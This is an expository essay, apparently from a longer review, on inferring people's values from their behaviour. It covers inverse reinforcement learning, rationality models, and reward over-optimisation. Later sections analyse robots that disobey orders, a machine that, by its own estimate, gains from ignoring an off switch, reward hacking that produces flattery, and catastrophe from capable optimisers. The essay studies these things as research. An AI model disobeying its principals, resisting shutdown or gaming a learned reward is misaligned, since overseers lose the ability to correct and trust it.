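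We can check this with the woman whose noise level was 0.5 when the observer assumed 1. The model's divergence is 0.067. If we know that the values of cake and salad differ by at most 2, c is about 0.07, and the squared error can be at most 1.9. The actual squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1. Skalse and Abate would call this error harmless because it only rescales the rewards, so the two papers can differ on which errors are serious.

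If behaviour hardly changes when the reward changes, as with the driver who always merges, the constant c is close to zero and the bound is useless. The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also show that the model's divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but this bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.89, the bound allows a divergence of 3.6. For comparison, a model that gives a fair coin a 1 per cent chance of landing heads has a divergence of 1.6.

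Their experiments were more encouraging than these worst cases. In simulated grids and a game in which players land a spacecraft, small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land, but the error shrank as the assumed model matched the players' real behaviour more closely.

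This is good evidence that better models help when the observer needs to find one number, the position of the landing pad. It doesn't conflict with the poor results of Chan and colleagues, whose models were often badly wrong. But the position of a landing pad is much simpler than a person's values, and Hong and colleagues exclude cases in which the correct model leaves several rewards possible. Their bound also applies only to the error in the reward, not to what someone could lose when a machine acts on it.

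### How would we notice?

A model can fit behaviour well and still be wrong. The observer with the wrong discount factor explained the woman's choices perfectly by raising today's reward from 3 to 4.6. A reward function that predicts people's judgements may also be a poor target for training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes an example in which training on a reward that looks predictive makes the responses less acceptable.

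Testing the model in a new environment can help if the right and wrong models make different predictions there. Suppose the woman has Boltzmann noise with σ = 1, and we delay the reward of 4 by another day. With her real factor of 0.5, the delayed reward is now worth 1 to her, so she takes today's reward 88 per cent of the time. In the observer's model, the delayed reward is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, and the model predicts that she takes today's reward 80 per cent of the time. A few hundred choices would probably be enough to tell the two models apart.

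But a new environment is not always a good test of inferred rewards. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of their mazes, kept the rewards the same, and checked how well each method predicted the person's moves. For the optimal person, the method that learned without a near-optimal start predicted best, getting 72 per cent of the moves right, although its inferred rewards were almost useless. The exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the available reward but predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good. The network in the first method had learned its planner and its rewards together, so the pair could predict well even though the rewards were no use to any other planner.

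Independent evidence about mistakes can test the two parts separately. One option is to give people a goal, as in the landing game, and measure how they fall short of it. The observer then has to assume they make similar errors when pursuing their own goals. Another option is to have someone label mistakes directly, as Horter and colleagues did for their judge. The labels need to come from a source other than the model being tested, or they will repeat its errors.

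Direct questions can also help, especially when the observer can't tell whether someone doesn't care about something or hasn't noticed it. Suppose a man shows a robot how to carry coffee across his desk and passes the cup over his laptop. He may not mind the risk, or he may not have thought about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a system that asks people to demonstrate the task again while paying attention to features their first demonstrations neglected. It treats the new demonstrations as more rational with respect to those features. If the man now steers the cup around the laptop, the robot has good reason to think his first route was an oversight.

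The robot still has to assume that he is more reliable when he is paying attention. That seems safe for coffee and laptops, but less safe when people have a reason to give a particular answer. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because experimenters who are wrong about which biases affect people's reports of their own values may never find out. The woman at the buffet might claim to regret the cake only because she thinks she ought to. If the pantry's model already treated cake as a temptation, her answer would seem to confirm the model, even though both could be wrong.

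## Can a more capable system get past the limit?

The pantry's designers may never be sure whether its owner really regrets the cake. But a much more capable system might predict her choices better, run better experiments, draw on what people have written about their mistakes, read signals from her brain, or simulate what she would think after a year of reflection. Each of these could settle some questions that her choices in the kitchen leave open.

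### Perfect prediction

Christiano grants the system everything that better prediction could provide. It has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

The table is a complete policy, so many pairs of values and planners fit it. Christiano adds that the usual way of improving an AI system can't determine which pair is right. Engineers normally keep the model that predicts the data more accurately, but a model in which the woman at the buffet loves cake can be as accurate as one in which she gives in to temptation. Doing better than she does requires a correct model of her mistakes, so Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

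Christiano accepts that inferring values from behaviour works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is optimising wouldn't help much, because the most principled answer is probably reproductive success. He thinks progress in cognitive science could produce a better answer, but that it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

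He also expects a full model of human errors to be about as hard to write as a full model of human behaviour. He may be right, but a machine can be useful without a full model. A pantry that modelled only temptation could help its owner on many evenings, as long as someone had established that temptation was the problem.

### How well do current models predict people?

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce fairly good predictions of human behaviour, and this has started to happen. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments.

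The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. It assigned an average probability of about 64 per cent to the choices people made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.) Centaur also beat the specialised models when the story in an experiment changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a task with two options gained a third.

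Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur understands the experiments. They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks tested. This is weaker evidence against understanding than it seems, because the transcripts still contained each person's earlier choices, and anyone who saw that the person had been pressing other keys would ignore the order too. But on two of the four tasks, Centaur beat the specialised models even when given only the earlier key presses, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence.

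In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and found that such patterns can't be the whole explanation. When they hid what people had seen and the feedback people had received, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

Oh and Gobet also tested how much model size matters. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion, perhaps because the remaining errors come from randomness in people's choices. Larger models had a clear advantage on new experiments, so greater capability seems to improve prediction mainly in unfamiliar situations. The eight models that were easiest to compare gave people's actual choices average probabilities of 36 to 45 per cent.

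A smart pantry has to predict one particular person, which is harder than predicting people in general. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people complete several kinds of task, then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from her choices in another. When the model predicted decisions involving risk or delay from a different kind of task, it gave the actual choice a probability of about 49 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Centaur. The improvement depended on giving the model that same person's earlier choices.

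Descriptions of people seem to help less. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave language models details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. These details changed the accuracy of the models' predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

These predictions will probably improve, but they don't separate values from errors. A model can correctly predict that a woman who avoided gambles in one task will avoid them in the next, whether she dislikes risk or overestimates her chance of losing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of Centaur, calls the model a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Psychologists may object that such a model leaves out the mechanism that produces a choice. The problem for the pantry's designers is that no separate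 part of the model shows what the woman wants.

Errors are also unusually easy to find in many of these experiments because the participants, like the tennis players, have a known goal, which is to earn as many points as they can. The woman at the buffet hasn't been given a goal, so her errors are harder to find.

### Predicting choices in a new situation

Christiano's table covers every situation, but a real system has records from only some of them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what those records reveal about an agent's choices in other situations. They assume that the agent knows what its actions lead to in the familiar environment and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its beliefs. They write about AI agents, but their results apply to any agent that meets these assumptions. The observer sees the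 agent's circumstances, its actions and the resulting utility.

In their main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call tablets and injections. Of every 100 patients, 40 have a particular blood pressure. Injections cure all 40 of them, while tablets cure 20. Each treatment also cures 20 of the other 60. The system knows these figures, so it gives injections.

Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The observer knows how the original 40 would respond, because nothing has changed for them. But nobody has seen how the other 60 respond at their new blood pressure. If the system believes that injections would cure all of those 60 and tablets none, it would expect injections to cure 100 patients and tablets 20. If it believes the opposite, it would expect injections to cure 40 and tablets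 80. Both beliefs fit everything on record, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system would choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when records are enough to rule out a choice after a change like this. In the example, injections would have to cure more patients than tablets even if everyone in the unobserved group responded only to tablets. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients had the right blood pressure to begin with, and injections still cured all of that group and tablets half. Injections would then cure at least 80 patients, while tablets would cure at most 40 + 20 = 60, so the observer could be sure the system would choose injections.

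An observer can predict more when the new situation resembles ones that were already common, and records from several environments also help. But if the observer knows only that something has changed, not how, then no amount of data from the old environment rules out any choice the agent might make in the new one. If fairness means that a patient would have done just as well as a member of another group, the observer also cannot learn whether the agent thinks its decisions are fair, because every record is consistent with the agent believing that they are.

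These results assume that the observer can measure the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues something else, such as its own idea of health. If the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the measured utility, the observer again can't rule anything out from the records. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the observer's measure are also healthy by the agent's, there is still a limit on how strongly the agent could prefer tablets, but it loosens from 40 cures per 100 patients to 64.

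For a person, the relationship between what we can measure and what she wants is what we are trying to find. A more capable system might know far more about blood pressure, and so could rule out some beliefs about how patients would respond. That would help it predict a well-informed agent, but would help less with someone whose beliefs were wrong, unless the system also knew what that person believed.

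### Testing people by withholding rewards

A system can also change what people experience and watch how they respond. Choices alone couldn't distinguish Tom, who misremembers his meals in a fixed way, from Sam, who remembers accurately but faces different restaurants. The second half of Biechy and colleagues' paper describes an experiment that can identify a user with confirmation bias.

The observer picks an option that the user already likes and makes it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user notices the failures and loses confidence in the option, while a user with confirmation bias mistakes them for successes and becomes even more confident. If the user still picks the same option next time, the observer classifies her as biased.

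Suppose a diner's beliefs about her favourite restaurant are equivalent to having had five good meals there and one bad one. She puts the probability that her next meal will be good at 5/6, or 83 per cent. After 16 forced bad meals, an unbiased diner would put it at 5/22, or 23 per cent, and would usually go elsewhere. A biased diner who remembered every one of those meals as good would put it at 21/22, or 95 per cent, and would almost certainly return.

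Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can make the error rate arbitrarily low with a finite number of failures, and they give a formula for a number that is always enough. The proof requires the biased user to be so confident at the start that she will probably never notice a failure. In the example above, with two less promising restaurants as alternatives, the formula gives 260 failures for an error rate of at most 10 per cent. In simulations, 16 failures were enough to classify 95 per cent of users correctly.

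A gentler version lets the user choose freely and makes the option fail only when she picks it. This took 27 rounds in the simulations, but an unbiased user faced about 10 failures on average instead of 16, because she soon tried something else.

The simulated bias was so extreme that the user had only about a 0.2 per cent chance of ever noticing a failure, however many there were. In simulations with weaker biases, when the user would notice about 1 in 12 failures at the start, the forced version reached the target in 18 rounds and the gentler one in 34. When she would notice about 1 in 9, the forced version needed 24 rounds, but the gentler one still hadn't reached the target after 600.

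For a fixed distortion, the test can fail completely. Suppose Tom remembers a tenth of his good meals as bad but always remembers bad meals correctly. A forced failure then seems like a bad meal to both Tom and Sam, so they keep making the same choices with the same probabilities. If Tom remembered some bad meals as good, forced failures would affect the two men differently. Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how many forced failures the observer would need in that case.

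The guarantee also depends on which users the observer considers. The observer compares a biased user with an unbiased one who has the same initial beliefs, and assumes that both update those beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose by Thompson sampling. The observer has to know these initial beliefs to calculate how long the test should be. A woman who keeps eating at a friend's restaurant out of loyalty is neither kind of user. She would still go back after 16 terrible meals, and the test would classify her loyalty as a bias.

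Biechy and colleagues expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, damage their trust or drive them away, and they argue that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have consented to, using real evidence against what the person believes. A more capable system might need fewer failures because it could choose more informative ones, but it would still need a list of explanations to choose between.

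Biechy and colleagues also used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. Given only the choices, it did no better than chance, as the theory predicts. When it was also given where the failures had been forced, its verdicts were 68 per cent accurate. Its confidence scores were more informative, and at best ranked a biased user above an unbiased one 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then used the same model as the user. When it had strong reasons to expect success, it reported up to 35 per cent of failures as successes, so an AI observer may share the bias it is meant to detect.

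### Learning from what people write

People often write about their mistakes, in diaries, advice columns, novels and psychology textbooks. A language model trained on this material learns from many accounts of people who swore off cake and gave in, including what they thought about it the next day. It may be able to pick up many of the normative assumptions that people share, so designers wouldn't have to write them down.

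The best reason to think capable AI systems will get around the limit in practice is that they can learn from human writing what people usually regard as a mistake. The theorem concerns an observer that assumes nothing about how people plan. A system with this knowledge would give little weight to the idea that a person always picks whatever she values least.

Writing also contains people's reasons. De Font-Reaulx points out that an IRL system that sees Miriam get her flu vaccine might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It then couldn't infer that she wants to avoid the flu. A system that knew why people get vaccinated could make that inference. De Font-Reaulx thinks it could even infer people's attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened, because these would destroy so much else people value.

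Writing and answers to direct questions are behaviour too. To learn values from them, the system has to assume that people are mostly sincere and mostly right about their mistakes. That seems safe when someone says they put salt in their coffee by mistake, but less safe for subjects on which people deceive themselves.

Writers also disagree, and a model's training determines whose judgements have the most influence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to predict moral judgements, including Delphi, a system that learned from 1.75 million judgements made mostly by educated Americans. Larger language models agree closely with the average answers in the Moral Machine study, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. But the models' preferences are much more extreme than people's. Where people are divided, a model may choose the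 same side almost every time. Its answers can also change with the language of the question or the character it has been told to play.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a version of the Moral Machine test in 107 languages, in which most of the 19 models agreed only weakly with each country's preferences. Matching the national average would still miss differences within a country, where values vary with age and social position. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) includes a study in which language models consistently favoured self-expression over survival, but their other value preferences varied widely between models and dilemmas.

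These tests show that a designer who relies on a language model's judgement accepts a particular mixture of human opinions, often without knowing what is in it. They don't show that language models are bad at recognising everyday mistakes, because they deliberately use questions people disagree on.

Models can be very good at working out what people believe. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested whether models could track the beliefs of characters in stories and plan according to those beliefs. On 91 stories, Claude identified all 455 beliefs correctly, but only 309 of its 455 plans were the best available from the character's point of view. Smaller models had more trouble identifying the beliefs. After the characters had moved around, these models got only 53 to 62 per cent of the details right about what each character had learned.

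Even a good plan was weak evidence that a model had taken a character's perspective, because in 96 per cent of the cases on which the models were compared, the best plan given the true facts was also the best plan given the character's beliefs. Researchers can check answers about stories like these against what each character saw, but they have no comparable way to check whether the woman's cake was a mistake.

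### Reading the brain

Brain data could distinguish people who act alike. A recording might show whether Tom enjoyed a meal at the time, or whether Ines expected rain more strongly than Ruth did. De Font-Reaulx distinguishes reward, which is how good an experience feels in itself, from value, which includes everything the person expects to follow. Choices reflect value, so Miriam's visit to the clinic looks the same whether she likes injections or fears the flu. If the brain handles reward and value separately, an observer could tell from recordings which of these was true.

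But researchers also have to learn what a signal means, normally by recording it in cases where they already know the answer. To find a signal of belief, for example, they can show people evidence whose strength they control. Cases in which they already know what someone values are harder to find. Suppose they train a program to predict the woman's choices from her brain activity. The signal it finds will probably rank cake above salad. If they train it to predict how she rates the same foods the next morning, it may find a signal that ranks salad higher. Both readings could be accurate, and the researchers would still have to decide which signal represents her values.

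Language models give some idea of what complete access might be like, because researchers can record everything that happens inside them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a model moving around a grid, over 3,194 steps, to find out whether its bad moves came from false beliefs about the grid, unsuitable preferences, or a failure to act on its beliefs and preferences. The researchers decoded the model's beliefs from its internal activity and could check them against the true layout. To infer its preferences, they used a form of IRL with the rationality parameter β set to 1. This access gave them direct evidence about the model's beliefs, but they still had to assume how its preferences led to actions. Researchers with the same access to a person might also have to make such an assumption.

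### Simulating reflection

A very capable system might simulate the woman thinking about her diet for a year, with all the relevant information, and then ask the simulated woman what she wants. It could run the simulation 1,000 times, varying her starting mood and the order of the arguments. If she chose salad in nearly every run, this would be strong evidence that her preference didn't depend on either. A real person couldn't provide this evidence, because nobody can live through the same year twice.

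However, Christiano's table already contains all these answers. It lists what she would do after any sequence of observations, including a year of reading and conversation. So for an observer who knows her complete policy, simulated reflection adds no new data, only a rule that some entries in the table count for more than others. Many people would accept that rule, but behaviour can't justify it. Someone also has to decide what she should read, whom she should talk to, when the simulation should stop, and whether the pantry should follow the majority if 600 versions choose salad and 400 choose cake.

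Evidence from AI systems shows that answers to questions can fail to match actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences from their answers and uses the estimates to predict their choices in the last round of several games. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than their answers implied. Planning ahead can't explain this, since there were no later rounds. The answers may have been misleading, the choices may have been errors, or the games may have brought out different preferences. The same three explanations would be possible if a simulated woman praised salad but kept taking cake.

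The simulation also has to be accurate. Nobody has records of people reflecting under ideal conditions for a year, so the system would be predicting behaviour in a new environment, with the difficulties that Bellot and colleagues describe. The simulation might also make her more rational than she is. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models made consistent, rational choices that didn't reproduce human decision-making.

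In a 2026 study, Binz and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Before this stage, each new generation predicted people's behaviour better than the last. Post-training made the predictions worse, and the decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. An assistant asked to simulate the woman's reflection might therefore attribute some of its own good sense to her and conclude that she would choose salad. This may be avoidable, since the extra training that produced Centaur improved predictions even on tasks it hadn't covered.

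### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Even a system that understood the woman perfectly might not help her. Suppose the pantry includes a language model that can explain why she would regret the cake. If the pantry's designers trained the part that shops to maximise how much she eats, it would keep buying cake. It might even use the model's understanding of her to choose the cakes she finds hardest to resist.

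De Font-Reaulx sets this problem aside by assuming that the AI system already has the goal of maximising the values it infers. That is reasonable in a paper about inference, but designers have to give the system that goal. They have to decide which of its many judgements about her should guide its actions, and train it to act on them. The system may be able to report that most people would side with her regret, that a minority would side with her craving, and that she changes her mind between dinner and breakfast. These judgements would be equally accurate whether the system was trained to serve her regret or her craving.

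The table shows what each resource could contribute if it worked well.

| Resource | Ambiguity it could remove | Assumption still needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better prediction | What she will do, especially in situations like those on record | Which of her choices are mistakes |
| Better experiments | Which of several listed explanations is right, if they predict different responses | Which explanations belong on the list |
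| Human writing | Whether to take seriously explanations that almost everyone would reject | Whose judgements to trust when people disagree |
| Brain data | Some differences in belief or feeling between people who act alike | Which signals count as values |
| Simulated reflection | Whether her answer depends on haste, missing information or the order of the arguments | Which conditions to simulate, and why the result should overrule her other choices |

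## Do the assumptions matter more as capability grows?

Suppose the pantry's designers wrongly assume that its owner's cravings are what she values. If the pantry can only reorder what she usually buys, she'll eat about as much cake as she would have anyway. The same mistake could do far more harm in a system that ran most of her life. Such a system could put her in situations unlike any on record, would pursue its estimate of her values harder, and would probably be more confident in that estimate.

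### One new option

Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can imply opposite choices once actions lead somewhere new, as in the earlier example where the destinations swapped. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which adding a single option is enough to cause this. The story below retells that example with invented numbers.

A woman's ordinary days at home are worth 0 to her. She waits 100 days on average for a chance to get away, then spends a day at the airport, worth −1, and a day on holiday, worth 20, before going home. Her days then average (20 − 1)/102 = 0.19, so the trips are worth taking. An observer notices that she heads for the airport whenever she can, and concludes that a day there is worth +1 to her. This error is harmless if a system can only decide whether to book her trips. Her days with trips average (20 + 1)/102 = 0.21 under the observer's reward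 function, so the system correctly books them.

Now suppose the system can also keep her at the airport. A permanent stay scores 1 per day under the observer's reward function, nearly five times as much as travelling, but −1 per day under her own, the worst average any policy could give her.

The observer has mistaken a means for an end. Van Roy describes a theorem about this kind of example. If the degree of confusion stays fixed, however slight it is, the best policy under the mistaken reward function becomes the worst under the true one once the final reward is large enough and rare enough. He expects the confusion to be common when systems learn from choices, because people choose things partly for what they expect to follow. He also describes an experiment in which it occurred. Researchers trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by asking people which of two short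 clips they preferred. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the program got to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

### Optimising a wrong estimate harder

A stronger system also searches more thoroughly for whatever its estimate ranks highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a formal account of what this does to a language model trained on human feedback. Training makes the probability of each response proportional to

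original probability × exp(learned reward/λ),

where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The learned reward is partly the response's true acceptability and partly some irrelevant feature that the raters happened to favour. In the paper's example, acceptability makes up 60 per cent of the learned reward. Suppose that the irrelevant feature is flattery:

| Response | Original probability | True acceptability | Flattery | Learned reward |
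| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Gushing | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability is 0.74 before training. It rises to 0.82 with λ = 0.1 and 0.86 with λ = 0.03, because training mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones. It then falls to 0.78 with λ = 0.01 and 0.55 with λ = 0.005, and it approaches 0.4 as λ approaches zero, since the model then gushes every time. The learned reward keeps rising as λ falls. The learned reward would also have looked useful in a test on the original responses, because gushing was rare and the good responses scored higher than the mediocre ones.

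Harder optimisation can therefore create the unfamiliar situations that the airport example depended on. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the evaluator is least reliable.

An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a learned reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. It still ranks the responses correctly, so choosing the best of more and more samples can't make the result systematically worse. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects. A rationality model that treats temptation as value has errors of this kind, because it overrates whatever people find hardest to resist.

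More data would help if the only problem were estimation error, but perhaps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what a system can gain from M comparisons between responses:

gain ≤ spread × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The spread is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is how far the system may move from its original policy (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is not the constraint, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37 per cent. The researchers tested the predicted growth over this range, using a large model to supply the "true" rewards and smaller models that learned from its choices. The formula's dependence on M explained at least 97 per cent of the variation in the best gain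 when the choices contained no errors, and about 95 per cent when they contained Boltzmann errors.

In their theory, optimising past this limit wastes effort but needn't do harm. If the system scores each response by its average reward given the data, the responses it picks are on average exactly as good as their scores. This guarantee requires a correct model of how people's choices depend on rewards. The theory and the experiments both used choices that were perfect or had Boltzmann errors, so they don't show what happens when people choose in some other way and the system has the wrong rationality model.

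Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or even random behaviour would be safe. They argue that avoiding this requires limiting the system's capabilities, and that the right limit also produces valuable outcomes. The flattery example has such a limit at around λ = 0.03, but designers who could see only the learned reward could not tell that they had passed it.

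### Sure of the wrong thing

Suppose the pantry considers only two possibilities, that its owner values cake either 1 more or 1 less than salad. It assumes Boltzmann errors with σ = 1 and starts with even odds. Each time she takes cake, the odds that she prefers cake are multiplied by e, or about 2.7, and each time she takes salad, they are divided by e. If she takes cake on 7 of the first 10 evenings, the odds reach e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and if she takes it on 73 of 100, they reach e⁴⁶, or about 10²⁰ to 1. In fact, she prefers salad and keeps giving in to temptation. The pantry's two possibilities don't include that account, so no amount of evidence can lead the pantry to it.

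This sort of confidence affects whether a system listens to people. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can disobey a person's orders. The robot infers her preferences from her orders and does what seems best for her. If its model is right, the ideal version of this robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if she makes mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are right.

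A robot with a wrong model still becomes disobedient, but for bad reasons. In simulations, robots whose models left out features that the person cared about disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features disobeyed less than a robot with the correct model, but still ended up doing as well as possible. So it seems safer for a model to include too many features than too few. Assuming the wrong noise level was again harmless, at least for a robot that used the best-fitting reward function.

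Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. A robot with the right model would nearly always have obeyed, so a robot that often would have disobeyed should treat its model as wrong and keep obeying from then on. In the simulations, this helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

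The check could even catch the reversed planner. A robot that assumed people ordered the opposite of what they wanted would see that it would have disobeyed almost every order, and would go back to obeying. But the check wouldn't catch the pantry's error. When its owner asks for cake, the pantry infers that she likes cake, so it would have bought cake anyway.

### What a stronger system could do about it

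A more capable system might also make better assumptions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that knew they believed the hand had grasped the ball could conclude that they wanted it grasped, even though the hand had missed.

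Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to model people's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it covers every combination of values and feedback that the exact one allows, and if the feedback determines the values within it. They suggest building such models from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, but the proposal is preliminary and untested.

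A broader model is more likely to include the truth but can also leave more questions open. If the pantry's model allowed for temptation, the pantry would no longer be certain that its owner loved cake, but it couldn't tell from her choices alone whether she did. This uncertainty would still be an improvement, because the pantry might then ask her about it in the morning or buy only things she would welcome either way, such as fresh milk.

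Better assumptions won't necessarily make up for greater power. If the chance of a serious error fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while the harm it would do grew a hundredfold, the expected harm would still be ten times larger. The expected harm also depends heavily on how the system acts when it can't rule out any of several candidate reward functions.

### Acting on several candidate rewards

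Suppose the pantry has two hypotheses, that its owner loves cake and that she regrets eating it, and assigns them equal probability. It can stock a shelf of cake, a single slice or none.

| Action | If she loves cake | If she regrets it | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shelf of cake | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −5 | 5 |
| A single slice | 6 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
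| No cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Averaging multiplies each payoff by the probability of its reward function and picks the action with the highest total, which here is the full shelf. The worst-case rule picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest, which is stocking no cake. Minimax regret measures how far each payoff falls short of the best available under the same reward function, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Stocking no cake has a shortfall of 10 if she loves it, and a full shelf has a shortfall of 5 if she regrets it, but a single slice has a shortfall of at most 4, so this rule picks the slice.

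The rules also depend on how the two reward functions compare, which her choices may not reveal. Doubling every number in the "regrets it" column changes only the units of that reward function, but averaging then favours the slice. Adding 20 to every number in that column doesn't change the order of the averages or affect regret, but it makes the worst-case rule choose the shelf. Designers could avoid the second problem by measuring rewards relative to what would happen if the pantry did nothing, provided they can agree on what doing nothing means.

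There is some evidence that caution helps. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining several learned reward functions, or marking down uncertain estimates, reduced the damage from over-optimisation. However, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward functions didn't eliminate the problem. Reward functions learned from the same choices with the same rationality model tend to share that model's errors, so they can agree and still be wrong.

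A designer who tried to be safe by including every reward function that fits the behaviour would get no useful advice, because the negation of each one would fit too. Any action that was better than doing nothing under one would be worse under the other, so the worst-case rule would never recommend acting. Averaging each pair with equal weights would make every action worth zero. The designer would have to decide which reward functions to take seriously before caution could help.

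### Letting someone press the off switch

Some researchers hope that a machine will let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose goal is to do whatever is best for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling her its plan and letting her decide whether to switch it off.

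Suppose the action is worth +1 or −1 to her with equal probability, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average. If she is rational, she permits the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is better in that case because the machine learns from her decision which it is.

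People aren't perfectly rational, and their mistakes can outweigh the benefit of deferring to them, which shrinks as the machine learns. Suppose the machine expects an action to be worth 1, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Deferring to a perfectly rational person then adds 0.08 to the expected value. Once the machine has learned enough to halve the standard deviation, deferring adds only 0.004. If the person blocked every bad action but also 1 per cent of good ones by mistake, deferring would still add 0.07 in the first case but would lose 0.006 in the second. The machine would then do better, by its own estimate, to ignore the off switch. Sometimes we want that, as in the paper's example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

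The paper also proves, for normally distributed beliefs, that deferring can be the best option only if she is on average more likely to permit an action when it is worth more to her. This condition on her planner can fail in ordinary life. If the pantry asks at dinner whether it may order a cake, she may be most likely to agree on the evenings when she will regret it most. *Human Control* (2023) proves a related guarantee that a machine will respect a shutdown request, under conditions that include the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown and the machine knowing what she has observed.

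With the reversed planner from earlier, she aims for what she values least. She then permits only the bad action, so deferring is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5, and the machine should not let her decide. The sensible pair and the reversed pair predict the same button presses, so no press can show which pair is true. When she permits an action, the sensible pair implies that the action was good and she chose well, while the reversed pair implies that it was bad and she chose badly.

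A machine that gives the sensible pair a probability of w values deferring at

0.5w − 0.5(1 − w) = w − 0.5.

If w = 0.99, deferring is worth 0.49. Even after a million presses, deferring on a new action with the same odds will still be worth 0.49. If w = 0.5, her answer wouldn't tell the machine whether the action was good, so deferring is worth nothing, even though the machine is about as uncertain as it can be about what she wants.

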